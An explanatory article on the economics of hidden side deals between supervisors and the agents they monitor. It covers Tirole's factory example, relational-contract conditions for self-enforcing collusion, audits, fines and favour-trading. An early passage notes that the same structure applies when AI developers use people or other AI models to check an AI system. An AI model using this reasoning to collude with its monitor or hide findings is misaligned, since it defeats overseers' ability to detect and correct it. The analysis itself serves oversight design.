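# Self-enforcing collusion between a monitored agent and its supervisor

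## What is a side deal between a monitored agent and its supervisor?

Many organisations pay one person to watch another. A factory owner has an engineer check a worker's output, shareholders hire an auditor to go through a manager's accounts, and governments send inspectors into firms. Economists call the party that wants the information the principal, the party being watched the agent, and the party that watches and reports the supervisor. A side deal is an understanding between the supervisor and the agent, hidden from the principal, in which the supervisor reports leniently and the agent gives something in return.

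Side deals between an agent and its supervisor are usually illegal, or at least against the organisation's rules, so neither side can sue the other for breaking one. A deal lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each side gains more by continuing than by cheating. Economists developed the theory for firms, regulators and auditors. The same arrangement exists when an AI developer has people or other AI models check what an AI system does, although the older cases are simpler.

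### The engineer, the worker and the owner

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, imagined a worker who makes pieces, some of which are faulty. The owner cannot tie pay to true quality, either because the faults come to light too late or because an owner who judged quality alone could always claim not to have seen it yet. The owner observes only delivery, so the owner hires a production engineer, who takes a sample of fixed size, counts the faulty pieces and writes a report.

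If the engineer and worker cannot exchange anything in secret, the owner can solve the problem cheaply by paying the engineer the same wage whatever the report. The engineer then gains nothing by lying and, bearing no risk, will accept the lowest wage that makes the job worth taking. The owner can cut the worker's pay as reported faults rise, exactly as if the owner had inspected the sample in person. A flat wage gives the engineer no reason to be honest either. Tirole dealt with this in a footnote by letting the engineer's pay rise by a tiny amount with each fault reported, which makes honesty strictly better, provided the engineer cannot exaggerate.

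Suppose the worker loses $10 for each faulty piece in the report, and the engineer finds five. An honest report costs the worker $50, while a report of two faults costs $20. The $30 difference is the stake, written U, which is what the agent gains when the supervisor hides an unfavourable finding.

The flat wage no longer guarantees honesty if the worker can give the engineer something without the owner noticing. Tirole called this a hidden transfer. The engineer loses nothing, or at most a few cents, by reporting two faults instead of five, so almost any split of the $30 leaves both of them better off.

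The owner might try to outbid the worker by paying the engineer $10 for every fault reported. Hiding three faults would then cost the engineer the same $30 that it saves the worker, leaving the pair nothing to share. This works if the two start bargaining only after the faults exist. If they agree on terms before the worker starts production, the engineer can promise to hand over the bonus, which cancels the worker's penalty and leaves the worker no reason to take care. With a larger bonus the pair would profit from faults, and with a smaller one they would go back to hiding them. Tirole concluded that the owner in this example does best to pay fixed sums, and then has no use for an engineer.

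Tirole acknowledged that the example is extreme, since the owner sees only delivery. If the owner can observe something related to quality, the engineer's pay can depend on it, giving the engineer a reason to press the worker. Tirole's better-known 1986 article has a setting of this kind, which Mookherjee (2009) restates in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. The owner sees revenue but does not know whether conditions were easy or hard. An agent who can pass off easy conditions as hard ones earns a rent, meaning income above what the agent's next best option would bring. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions were easy, and the agent would pay to have it suppressed.

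In this version, the owner can prevent the deal by rewarding the supervisor for handing over the proof and by weakening the agent's performance pay, which shrinks the stake. The cost depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk, because the supervisor receives the reward only when proof turns up. If the supervisor is indifferent to risk, preventing the deal costs the owner nothing extra. If the supervisor cannot tolerate any risk, the owner has to give up the rent that motivated the agent, and output falls.

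### What the supervisor can prove

The engineer's five faulty pieces are hard information, a finding that the supervisor can prove to the principal. A supervisor can hide hard information but cannot invent it. The engineer can report only two faulty pieces and show them to the owner as proof, but cannot report seven, because the worker would demand to see them.

Soft information has no evidence behind it beyond the supervisor's word. If the engineer reports that the worker seemed careless this week, nobody can check the claim, so the engineer can distort the judgement in either direction. This makes a lenient report easier to give, but it also lets the engineer blackmail a careful worker by threatening to call them careless. Most of the early theory left blackmail out because it assumed hard information, where the agent pays the supervisor to keep quiet about something true.

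A supervisor's power to hide findings creates a stake for a side deal only if hiding them benefits the agent. Martimort and Verdier (2003) make this point about their own model in *The Agency Cost of Internal Collusion and Schumpeterian Growth*, which places a firm with an owner, a supervisor and a manager in a model of economic growth. An engineer who could hide a worker's good pieces but not the faulty ones would have nothing to sell to the worker.

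### Favours instead of money

Tirole supported the claim that supervisors shade their reports with what he called casual empiricism. Much of it came from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied an accounting agency in Paris and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen sided with their workers most of the time, and that it was very hard to get information out of them about their own shops. Tirole added the examples of the US Department of Defense, which usually took its contractors' side when reporting to Congress, and the colonel who covers for his regiment. These anecdotes don't show how common side deals are, and a foreman may defend his workers simply because he thinks they are right.

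The reward in a side deal seems rarely to be cash. Workers can repay a foreman by avoiding unrest and strikes, by not complaining over the foreman's head, and by blaming higher management instead of the foreman when something goes wrong. Defence contractors took responsibility for the failures of government personnel, avoided strong dissent against official decisions they thought wrong, and later gave jobs to civil servants they had dealt with. Tirole noted that in some countries doctoral students customarily do research or write papers for the adviser who will recommend them. Such favours can also go from supervisor to agent, as when an official awards a desirable new contract to a company that has just done a plainly bad job.

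Tirole explains the lack of cash by arguing that if anyone learns that a contractor has paid an official, or a student an adviser, the payment more or less proves the deal. A favour can have an innocent explanation. A contractor who hires the official can point to the official's talent, and the principal cannot show otherwise, even if the principal saw the hiring happen. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, similarly argue that a firm that hires its former regulator can plausibly tell a court that it wanted the regulator's skill and knowledge.

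A case in *Managing Relational Contracts* (Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis, 2018) shows the difference between repaying a favour with money and repaying it with goodwill. In 2006 the American clothing retailer Aéropostale accused its chief merchandising manager, Christopher Finazzo, of taking more than $25 million in kickbacks from a supplier, South Bay, and paying it inflated prices in exchange. Finazzo had an innocent explanation for favouring South Bay, which was that it offered better quality and was willing to adapt to Aéropostale's needs. That defence might have succeeded if South Bay had repaid him only in goodwill. But the kickbacks were on record, and a court convicted both him and South Bay of fraud in 2013.

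The worker in the factory will probably do the engineer favours rather than hand over $15, such as staying late when the engineer is behind schedule or taking the blame when a sample goes missing. Favours are safer for both of them because the owner cannot prove they were part of a deal. But they also make the bargain harder to enforce, because the engineer cannot claim them as a debt.

### The assumption that someone enforces the deal

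For a long time, most of the theory avoided this difficulty. According to Mookherjee, Tirole treated the side deal in the 1986 article as an enforceable contract that the owner does not see. De Chiara and Schwarz report that later work typically did the same, and that economists often justified this assumption by appealing to emotions, reciprocity or reputation. In a large literature on supervisors who collude with agents, Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis could point to only "a few papers" on what changes when the deal has to be self-enforcing.

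The assumption gives the principal a worst case to plan for and keeps the mathematics short. Martimort and Verdier begin with it. They suppose that part of every hidden payment is lost, so a $1 bribe is worth only k dollars to the supervisor, with k between zero and one. To keep the supervisor honest, the principal must offer a reward of at least k times the stake. If the stake U is $30 and k is one half, a $15 reward is enough. As k approaches one, the required reward approaches $30.

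The problem is that k is simply assumed. Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, pointed out that if the two sides could enforce any side contract they liked, there would be no reason to expect long relationships to differ from short ones. An engineer on a one-day visit could sell silence as easily as one who had worked beside the same people for ten years. Almost nobody believes that, and neither did Tirole. In the 1985 paper he called the repetition of the relationship between supervisor and agent "a widespread enforcement mechanism", and he thought that honour, social custom and reluctance to hurt someone face to face mattered mainly in brief encounters. His formal model used money as a stand-in for all of these. He wrote that he could have modelled reputation explicitly, but that this would have lengthened the analysis without adding much to his points. It adds considerably more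 when the question is how long to leave a supervisor with the same agent, and Martimort and Verdier go on to drop the assumption and derive k from the relationship itself.

### Playing the same game every week

Repetition matters because the engineer does a favour before the worker returns it. Suppose the engineer takes one sample, writes one report and leaves. If the engineer reports only two of the five faults, the owner pays the worker accordingly, and the worker keeps the $30 whether or not they return the favour. A worker who cares only about personal gain won't return it. An engineer who expects this will report all five faults and take the few cents for honesty.

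If the engineer samples the same worker's output every week, the worker has reason to care about next week's report as well as this week's. Li and Powell describe the general principle as putting the future at stake. Self-interested people cooperate because they do not want to lose the benefits of later dealings. Economists call an informal agreement of this kind a relational contract. Legitimate businesses also depend on these agreements, for instance when a buyer trusts a supplier to deliver a quality that no written contract could specify.

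In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do after anything that might have happened so far. Martimort and Verdier give both players a strategy of cooperating until cheated. In the factory, the engineer hides faults as long as the worker has repaid all earlier leniency, but reports honestly forever after a single failure to repay. The worker repays as long as the engineer has always been lenient, but never does another favour after a single honest report.

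Two such plans form an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own plan. The threats in the plans must also be believable. They are believable here because, once trust has gone, the engineer expects no favours in return for leniency and so has no reason to report dishonestly, while the worker expects no leniency and so has no reason to offer favours. For the same reasons, starting out honest and staying that way is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes a side deal possible but not inevitable.

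Each player must also be able to tell when the other has cheated, which is much easier for the worker than for the owner. The worker knows how carefully they did the week's work and can judge from their pay whether the engineer was lenient, while the owner has only the report. Tirole gave this as one reason why a supervisor is more likely to side with the agent than with the principal, even if the supervisor expects to deal with both for years.

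How much a player values future gains depends on patience and on the chance that the pair will still be together. Patience is the value a player puts on a gain next period compared with the same gain now. If the interest rate is 5 per cent per period, $1 next period is worth about 95 cents today. The player will not receive that dollar if the worker quits, the engineer moves to another plant or the firm closes. The continuation factor, β, is patience multiplied by the chance that the pair is still together next period. Martimort and Verdier build their factor from an interest rate and the chance that a newer competitor drives the firm out of business.

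If the interest rate is 5 per cent and the pair has a 90 per cent chance of staying together each period, β is 0.9 divided by 1.05, or about 0.86. A benefit of $1 in every future period, for as long as the pair lasts, is worth $6 today. If the chance of staying together drops to 50 per cent, β falls to about 0.48 and the same stream is worth about 91 cents.

A worker whose future benefits from the deal are worth $6 for every dollar of weekly benefit has much more to lose by cheating the engineer than one whose future benefits are worth 91 cents. No court will order either worker to return the engineer's favour. How much must the future benefits be worth for a worker to return it anyway?

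## When can a side deal hold if no court will enforce it?

A worker who cares only about personal gain will return the engineer's favour if the future benefits of the deal are worth at least as much as what the worker gives up by returning it. A larger return favour makes the deal harder to sustain, because the worker gives up more today and gains less from every later round. Economists first made this calculation for ordinary jobs, where employers and workers rely on promises that are legal but impossible to prove in court.

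### From unwritten pay to secret favours

Most employment contracts fix the hours and the wage but not how well the employee must work, since a court could rarely measure that. In *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, MacLeod and Malcomson (2023) trace the theory of implicit contracts to this gap. In 1984 Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz proposed that employees work hard to keep a job that pays better than their alternatives. In 1987 Clive Bull analysed bonuses that a firm has no legal duty to pay but pays anyway to protect its reputation with later employees.

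The 2023 paper looks back on a 1989 article of the same name by MacLeod and Malcomson. They asked which promises, of any form, could hold if a court could verify only the payments and whether the person was employed. They found that the firm and employee must together gain enough from continuing, but it doesn't matter which of them gets the gain. If the employee gets it, they have a reason to work to keep the job. If the firm gets it, it will pay a bonus to keep the employee, which gives the employee a reason to work. Contractual severance pay only moves the gain from one side to the other, so it can't save a promise that would otherwise fail.

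Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) extended the theory to cases where the firm cannot see the employee's effort or costs. He found that the best agreement can often use the same terms in every period, although the need for self-enforcement limits how much pay the firm can promise.

A side deal has the same structure, with the worker as the buyer and the engineer selling leniency. The main difference is that the owner wants the deal to fail. The owner decides what the engineer earns by reporting honestly, and can use that reward to shrink what the pair gain from colluding. Martimort and Verdier calculated how large the reward has to be.

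### The condition

Suppose the engineer finds faults every week and the stake is always U. The owner pays the engineer a reward, s, for each honest report. The engineer reports first. If the report is lenient, the worker keeps U and then decides whether to do the engineer a favour worth b. If either cheats once, the deal ends for good.

Receiving $1 this week and in every later week that the pair is together is worth 1/(1 − β) today, where β is the continuation factor. An engineer who abandons the deal collects s each week, worth s/(1 − β) today, while one who keeps to it collects b each week, worth b/(1 − β). The engineer will therefore keep to the deal only if b is at least s.

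The worker decides after the lenient report, when U is already safe. Doing the favour costs b now. It also preserves a deal that brings in U − b every week from next week on, which is worth β(U − b)/(1 − β) today. The worker does the favour if

b ≤ β(U − b)/(1 − β), which simplifies to b ≤ βU.

The engineer needs at least s and the worker will give at most βU, so the deal is possible only if

s ≤ βU.

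The owner can break it by setting s above βU.

In the factory, U was $30. For the pair with a 90 per cent chance of staying together, β was about 0.857, so the worker will do a favour that costs up to $25.71. At that limit, the worker keeps $4.29 a week, and the future weeks together are worth exactly what the favour costs. For the pair with a 50 per cent chance, β was about 0.476 and the limit is $14.29. A $20 reward for honesty would break only the deal between the pair with a 50 per cent chance.

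The result has the same form as the one for an enforced deal, where the reward had to be k times the stake, but with β in place of k. It is as if a share 1 − β of every payment were lost, although the worker actually keeps that share. At the largest possible favour, the worker keeps (1 − β)U every week. This stream is worth U today, which is exactly what the worker could take by cheating once, so a worker left with any less would cheat.

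The condition is the same if the worker has to do the favour first. The worker would then do a favour b worth up to U, because an engineer who has received nothing will report the faults. The engineer is now the one tempted to cheat, by accepting the favour, reporting honestly anyway and collecting s as well. The engineer resists only if s is no more than βb, so the limit is again βU. This is the principle from the 1989 article on employment. The pair's joint gain from colluding is U − s each week, and the future value of that gain has to cover the temptation s, whoever faces it.

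The stake may also change over time. In Martimort and Verdier's model, a firm's technology stays fixed while wages in the rest of the economy rise, so the firm produces less each period and its manager has less to hide. Expecting this decline lowers the enforceable share further. If the stake shrinks by 5 per cent a period, the share is 0.95 times β.

### When the supervisor rarely finds anything

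The derivation assumes that there is something to hide in every period, but many supervisors find nothing wrong most of the time. The firm in Martimort and Verdier's model also faces easy conditions only some of the time, yet their condition for the agent includes a stake in every future period, so it omits the probability of a finding. Adding that probability, p, to the calculation is simple.

At the start of a period, before anyone knows whether there will be a finding, the deal is worth V to the agent. With probability p there is one, and the agent gains U − b. The deal then continues, with its future weighted by β:

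V = p(U − b) + βV, so V = p(U − b)/(1 − β).

Once the supervisor has hidden a finding, the agent pays b only if b is no more than βV. Substituting for V and collecting the terms in b gives

b ≤ βpU / (1 − β(1 − p)).

If p is 1, this reduces to βU. The supervisor still needs b to be at least s, because both the reward and the payment come only when there is a finding.

If the stake is 100, β is 0.98, and there is a finding in one period out of ten on average, the numerator is 9.8 and the denominator is 0.118, so the agent can credibly pay about 83. With a finding every period, the agent could credibly pay 98. The table gives the largest credible payment, out of a stake of 100, for this pair and for the two pairs in the factory.

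| Continuation factor β | Finding every period | One period in 10 | One period in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 98 | 83 | 33 |
| 0.857 | 86 | 38 | 6 |
| 0.476 | 48 | 8 | 1 |

The fraction that multiplies U is the average value today of a dollar that will arrive with the next finding. Even a pair that expects to stay together for years may therefore be unable to sustain a deal if the next chance to be lenient is far off. This is one reason frequent small favours can work better than a single large one. The probability of a finding may also depend on the deal itself, because a worker who expects the engineer to hide faults has less reason to avoid them. More faults mean more frequent findings, which make the deal easier to sustain.

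### Paying for honest reports

A reward above the limit stops the deal, but it may be expensive. In the example with a stake of 100 and a limit of 83, the principal has to pay the supervisor more than 83 for every honest finding. Without a supervisor, the agent keeps the whole 100. Martimort and Verdier conclude that hiring a supervisor is always worthwhile, because β is below one and so the reward is smaller than the stake. But the supervisors in their model have no other job available and will work unpaid when there is nothing to find. A real supervisor needs a salary, and when β is close to one the saving may not cover it.

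They also conclude that the principal never gains by letting the deal go ahead. De Chiara and Schwarz, by contrast, find that a government may sometimes prefer to tolerate capture, where the regulator serves the firm instead of the public. If the firm is very patient, or deals with the regulator often, it can credibly promise so much that outbidding it would cost the government too much. When the firm's reward is a future job, they recommend that only regulators who failed to produce evidence against the firm be barred from joining it. The firm could then no longer reward leniency with a job, but regulators who did produce evidence could still take their expertise there.

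A reward for unfavourable findings is safe only if the supervisor cannot invent them. An engineer who receives $26 for every report of faults would profit from reporting faults in perfect work. Martimort and Verdier, like De Chiara and Schwarz, avoid this problem by assuming hard information, which the supervisor cannot fabricate. With soft information, the same payment could replace lenient reports with unfairly harsh ones.

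The owner might also break the promise to pay, because withholding the reward after receiving the honest report would save money. Martimort and Verdier examine a case in which this promise has to be self-enforcing too. If the owner fails to pay once, the engineer begins colluding with the worker in the next period. Let G be the value of an honest report to the owner. By the same algebra as for the worker's favour, the owner will keep paying if the reward s is no more than βG. Since the required reward is βU, β cancels and the owner keeps the promise as long as G is at least U. In their model it always is, because an honest report recovers at least what the worker would have kept. To simplify the analysis, they assume the owner can see what really happened but cannot prove it, although they expect similar results when the owner cannot see it.

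#### Audits and fines

The principal can spend less on rewards by sometimes checking the supervisor's reports. Martimort and Verdier suppose the principal verifies a report with probability ε, perhaps through an outside auditor, and the agent pays the supervisor only if the lie goes undetected. The reward then needs to be only (1 − ε)βU. They leave out fines because a supervisor in their model can leave rather than accept a negative wage.

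Adding a fine, F, for a supervisor whom the audit catches is straightforward. A lenient report now brings b with probability 1 − ε and costs F with probability ε, so the supervisor will collude only if

b ≥ (s + εF)/(1 − ε).

Suppose the principal offers the supervisor a reward of 50. Without audits, a payment of 50 buys the supervisor's silence, and the agent in the earlier example can credibly offer up to 83. If the principal audits one report in five, the supervisor needs 62.50 to make up for the lies that audits expose. Adding a fine of 100 raises that to 87.50, which is more than the agent can credibly pay, so the deal fails. Without the reward, the fine would have to exceed about 332 to stop the deal. A fine that large is useless against a supervisor who can't pay it, but a combination of rewards, audits and moderate penalties may be affordable when none of them would be enough alone.

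### Why an agency might become easier to capture with age

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) applies this reasoning to government agencies. In it, capture develops from repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency. The extent of capture depends on how patient the politicians, the regulator and the firm are, and on what each knows. De Chiara and Schwarz note that every party in the model is long-lived and that the politicians cannot commit to paying the regulator in future. They describe the article as an attempt to explain why regulation becomes less efficient over time. An agency becomes easier to capture as it ages, and the response is to bind it with rules.

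In Martimort and Verdier's model, firms respond to capture with rules. When β is high, the owner would have to pay a large reward for honesty, so the owner instead asks for less output when the supervisor reports hard conditions. The manager then gains less by passing off easy conditions as hard ones. The firm loses some production, and the supervisor's report matters less. Martimort and Verdier compare the result to bureaucratic rules that leave little to the supervisor's discretion. They predict that firms in fast-growing economies, where newer competitors cut relationships short, will be less bureaucratic and will make pay depend more on performance.

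Collusion may also be easier for a pair that has colluded before. Martimort and Verdier represent this by making the first payment cost the agent an extra share, μ, while later payments cost only their face value. A new pair can then enforce a payment of at most βU/(1 + μ(1 − β)), whereas an established pair can still enforce βU. If the first payment costs double (μ = 1) and β is 0.857, a reward of 75 on a stake of 100 stops a new pair from starting, but breaking up an established pair takes 86. Martimort and Verdier took the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1982 that stable societies accumulate collusion over time.

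The evidence on US utility regulators does not fit this account well. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2007) found that longer terms of office went with more frequent reviews of electricity rates and lower household bills. If time in office mainly gave regulators a chance to build side deals, the opposite should have happened. Leaver's explanation is that officials who want to avoid public criticism accept inefficient decisions to keep interest groups quiet. The result does not refute Martimort, because the length of a commissioner's term is not the same as the age of an agency, but it does suggest that capture was not the strongest effect of longer terms in these commissions.

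Political independence may matter as well as age. In *Regulatory Inertia*, Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003) argue that freeing a regulator from political control gives it more opportunities to collude with interest groups and makes capture harder to deter. A government might still grant independence because doing so makes its policies harder for the next government to reverse.

### Which assumptions matter most?

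#### Can the principal change the reward over time?

The limit βU applies when the principal offers the same share of the stake in every period. Martimort and Verdier acknowledge that this restriction may matter, because nobody had worked out the best time-varying scheme against a self-enforcing deal. In a footnote they describe a scheme that would prevent collusion at almost no cost. The principal promises a very large reward for an honest report at some distant date. The supervisor will certainly be honest then, which ends the deal, so the agent has no reason to pay in the period before. The supervisor foresees this and reports honestly in that period too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present.

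They found this conclusion unpalatable and used it to argue for studying constant schemes. The footnote's argument also assumes that the pair would treat that one honest report as a betrayal. The pair could instead agree beforehand that the supervisor will collect the large reward and that the deal will resume in the next period. The agent would then lose one period of leniency and still have future leniency to protect. The principal's distant promise would also have to be believable, which is doubtful for a government that may not be in office by then.

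#### Can each side see what the other did and wants?

A deal is harder to sustain if one party can't tell whether the other cheated. Levin (2000), an earlier working paper with the same title as the 2003 article, found that when only one side observes performance, a self-enforcing agreement must carry some risk that the parties separate. For a side deal, the problem is worst when one party owes the other a vague favour. An engineer may not know whether the worker blamed someone else for a missing sample or forgot to mention it. The worker can stop doing the favour if the engineer forgives every doubtful case, but the deal may end over a misunderstanding if the engineer forgives none.

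The parties may also not know how much the relationship is worth to each other. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) studies an employer who privately knows how good its alternatives to the relationship are. An employer with good alternatives has less reason to keep promises but would like to appear committed, because employees work harder for a bonus they expect to receive. Halac shows that the choice of contract can never fully reveal whether the employer has good alternatives. When the employer sets the terms, either all employers promise small bonuses, or all promise large ones and those with good alternatives eventually fail to pay.

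The same reasoning suggests that a regulator should be wary of a contractor's generous promises. The contractor may know that it is about to leave the industry, and it can freely promise a large sum if it never intends to pay. A pair that appears to have a high β might therefore have to settle for a smaller deal or accept the risk of default.

#### Would the pair really stop after cheating?

If the worker fails to return a favour, both sides lose money by ending the deal, so they could gain by forgetting the incident and starting again. But a worker who expects forgiveness has no reason to return the favour. In their retrospective, MacLeod and Malcomson credit the economist Eric van Damme with a solution from 1989. The two sides keep cooperating, but all the future gains go to the one who was cheated.

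In the factory, the engineer could require a worker who has cheated to do a favour worth the full U before each report. The worker would then gain nothing from the deal, just as if it had ended, while the engineer would gain more than before and have no reason to renegotiate. If the engineer cheated, the worker could do favours worth only s, leaving the engineer no better off than with honest reporting. Both arrangements hold whenever s is no more than βU, so the original condition does not change.

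This solution works best with money. MacLeod and Malcomson note that a solution of this kind may not exist if one side dislikes risk, because moving a dollar between the parties then changes the total they share. Favours may cause a similar problem. A worker can stay late to help the engineer, but only so much extra work is useful, and an hour of it may help the engineer far less than it burdens the worker. The pair may then be unable to shift all the gains to the injured party and may have to rely on a threat to stop cooperating, which neither wants to carry out.

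#### What if the pair know when they will part?

The continuation factor covers a relationship that could end at any time, but not one that ends on a date everyone knows. On a known last day the worker has no reason to do the favour, so the engineer reports honestly. That leaves no future cooperation to lose on the day before, and the same reasoning rules out the deal on every earlier day. MacLeod and Malcomson assumed in 1989 that firms and employees live forever to avoid this problem.

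People in experiments often cooperate even when they know the number of rounds. David Kreps and colleagues offered an explanation in 1982, which MacLeod and Malcomson summarise. If some people return favours even when doing so does not benefit them, a selfish person may imitate them until near the end to keep the benefits of being trusted. A known last day may therefore weaken a side deal without preventing it. How much it does so depends on how many people return favours in this way, which is hard to observe.

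#### Will a pair that could collude do so?

The condition gives the largest reward at which a side deal can hold. A pair below that limit may not collude, because honest reporting is also an equilibrium. Smaller deals may also be possible, with any favour between s and βU.

Which of these happens depends on what the two expect of each other. MacLeod and Malcomson's retrospective describes experiments in which Jordi Brandts and MacLeod tested this by advising people how to play before a game. When the recommended equilibrium was stable, people generally followed the advice, even if another equilibrium would have paid everyone more. In complicated games with several stages, they often didn't follow it.

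Nobody recommends a deal to an engineer and a worker, and whoever suggests one first risks the other reporting it. They may go on for years with honest reports and no favours, even though the owner's reward is far below βU.

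## Why do small recurring favours work better than one large payment?

A small favour is easier to enforce than a large payment because withholding it saves little. The future of a deal with rare, large payments may be worth just as much, but the temptation to keep the money when a payment is due is many times greater.

Suppose two agents each have a continuation factor of 0.9. The first agent's supervisor finds something worth 10 to the agent every period. The second agent's supervisor finds something worth 100 to the agent, but only in one period out of ten on average. The average stake is 10 per period in both cases. Yet by the formula for the largest credible payment, the first agent can credibly pay 9 out of every 10, and the second only about 47 out of every 100.

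Suppose each agent has promised the supervisor 60 per cent of the stake. Both agents keep 4 per period on average, so the future of the deal is worth 36 to each of them today. The first agent owes 6, so not paying would save it far less than the 36 it would lose. The second owes 60, so it would come out 24 ahead by not paying, even after losing the 36. Its supervisor expects this and reports honestly.

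Frequent payments help only if the acts of leniency are also small and frequent. The second agent might pay the supervisor 9 every period, whether or not there is anything to hide. The temptation to break the deal would then shift to the supervisor, who could wait for a finding worth 100, report it and collect the principal's reward. Even if the agent pays each instalment after that period's report, the deal fails once the reward exceeds about 47.

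*Barter Relationships* (Prendergast and Stole, 2000) reaches a related conclusion about Russia, where people were trading goods directly. In its model, trust can make up for a lack of money only if the partners deal with each other often.

### Keeping a balance

The two agents above could always pay at once, but chances to do a favour are irregular. The engineer needs someone to stay late only in some weeks, and the worker may have to leave on time for reasons the engineer can't check. So the pair needs a rule that allows some missed favours but not all.

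The economist Markus Möbius modelled this problem in 2001. Two people get chances to help each other at random times, and only the person who has the chance knows about it. In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (2013), Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell describe the solution as a system of imaginary chips. Each person starts with a few. Whoever does a favour receives a chip from the other, and someone who has run out gets no more favours until they have done one. The engineer doesn't have to judge the worker's excuses, because a worker who makes too many runs out of chips.

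*Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2018) shows that a system of exchanging chips for favours can come close to full cooperation if both people are very patient. In the long run, every possible split of the chips is equally common. Ten chips can be split in eleven ways, so one time in eleven, a person with a chance to help finds that the other has no chips left, and the favour doesn't happen. With more chips, fewer chances would be missed.

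The patience of the person who is already ahead limits the stock of chips, because someone who holds nine will have to wait a long time to spend a tenth. If a favour costs $1 and is worth $2 to the recipient, then under Olszewski and Safronov's equations a very patient person's first chip is worth about $1.91 and the tenth about $1.09. For a less patient person, the tenth chip is worth less than the dollar it costs to earn, so they stop helping.

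Patience has a large effect. Suppose each person has a chance to help in one period out of four, never in the same period as the other. By the same equations, a pair with a continuation factor of 0.98 can use four chips and wastes a fifth of its chances to help. With a factor of 0.9, the pair can use only one chip, so the two have to take turns and they waste half of their chances.

Chips also work badly in lopsided relationships, and those between supervisors and agents will usually be lopsided because the two do different jobs and offer different things. An engineer who can be lenient every week will soon hold all the chips of a worker who can help only once a month. Olszewski and Safronov partly fix this by awarding a chip for a favour only with some probability, so that one side's favours can count for more than the other's. Cooperation may still be incomplete if there are more possibilities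 than being able to help or not, for instance if helping can be easy, difficult or impossible. With more than two people, it may also be unclear who owes whom.

### Why old debts shrink

Hauser and Hopenhayn's *Trading Favors* (2008) improves on the rule of one chip per favour by letting the exchange rate depend on how much one person already owes and letting old claims gain or lose value over time. Together, these changes raise the pair's payoffs considerably. In the best agreements, the debtor's position improves while nobody is doing favours, which Hauser and Hopenhayn call forgiveness.

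Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell get a similar result, and their model shows why a selfish creditor would go along with it. Suppose the worker owes the engineer a large favour. The engineer could stop doing favours until the worker repays it, pretending that the owner is watching too closely for another lenient report. If the debt shrinks with each quiet week, the engineer loses part of what it is owed by pretending, and so has a reason to keep doing favours before the last one is repaid. The pair gains more in total than if the debt stayed fixed and the engineer simply waited.

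The pair could also do without debts and instead risk a breakdown of the relationship after any period in which neither helps the other. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell find that this can work better than keeping track of debts when such periods are rare, because the pair is then seldom punished by accident. But the arrangement supports no cooperation if such periods are common and favours often produce no benefit. When an inspector rarely finds anything wrong, most periods pass without a favour, so a slowly shrinking debt seems more plausible.

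### Starting with a small favour

A small first favour lowers the risk of proposing a deal to someone who might report it. An engineer who overlooks one scratched piece has not admitted to anything, and can watch how the worker responds.

Joel Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* are about partners who don't know whether they can trust each other. The partners choose together how much is at stake, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. They generally start small and raise the stakes over time. In the second paper, Watson finds that two trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at the start. According to a summary of the research on the grants database Grantome, this is because a partner who wouldn't benefit from long-term cooperation may cheat early, when little is at stake.

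For this to work, the stakes must not rise too quickly. Suppose a worker is expected to return 60 per cent of each stake but has only an even chance of still being there next week. Cheating on a $10 stake saves them $6 now. If they repay and are still there next week, they can cheat then and keep the whole new stake. They will therefore cheat immediately if the stake rises by less than 20 per cent a week, and the engineer will lose only one small favour. If the stake jumps to $50 in the second week, they will repay the first favour and cheat later.

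In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested the idea with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more money by cheating, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat. People played two rounds, and the total stakes were fixed while the share in each round varied. Payoffs were highest when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. Andreoni and Samuelson also warn that when early stakes are low, a player gives up little by faking cooperation.

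In other experiments, *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) found that a gradual approach sometimes left the pair with less in total than a simple choice between full trust and none. Two trustworthy people who start small give up some early gains, which may be worth more than what they learn about each other. Neither study involved a forbidden deal, where a large opening offer is also dangerous because the other person might report it.

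Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell predict the opposite pattern for some pairs, who may begin with a "honeymoon" of full trust because neither yet owes the other anything. This is possible because each already knows what the other wants and is unsure only whether the other had a chance to help. Old friends may therefore skip the small first steps that strangers need.

A slow start can also protect existing deals. Ghosh and Ray study relationships in which someone who cheats has to begin again with a new partner at a low level of trust, which discourages cheating. This effect would matter most for an agent who can choose among several supervisors, such as a contractor who deals with many officials.

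### Combining several kinds of favour

The agent who could not credibly pay 60 out of 100 may be able to if the pair also exchanges small favours. Suppose they have both kinds of finding from the start of this section, a stake of 10 every period and a stake of 100 in one period out of ten, and the agent promises 60 per cent of each. The future of the relationship is now worth 72 to the agent. When both payments fall due, cheating saves 66, so the agent pays. The small favours are so easy to enforce that they help enforce the large one too.

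*Multilateral Interactions Improve Cooperation Under Random Fluctuations* (Li and Powell, 2018) traces this general point to Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston. In 1990 they found that in a predictable world, linking activities helps only if the activities differ, because linking two identical ones doubles both the value of future cooperation and the temptation to cheat. To show how broad real relationships can be, Li and Powell give the example of farmers in Shasta County, California, who dealt with one another over water, controlled burns, fence repair and the volunteer fire department.

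Li and Powell show that identical activities can help sustain a deal if the need for favours is random, although the deal usually can't cover every favour. Suppose an engineer checks both a worker's output and their safety record. Each check has an independent one-in-ten chance of producing a finding that is worth 100 to the worker to hide, and the worker has promised the engineer 60 for each one hidden. If the engineer hides everything, the worker will sometimes owe 120, but continuing the deal is worth only 72, so it fails, just as it would with one kind of finding.

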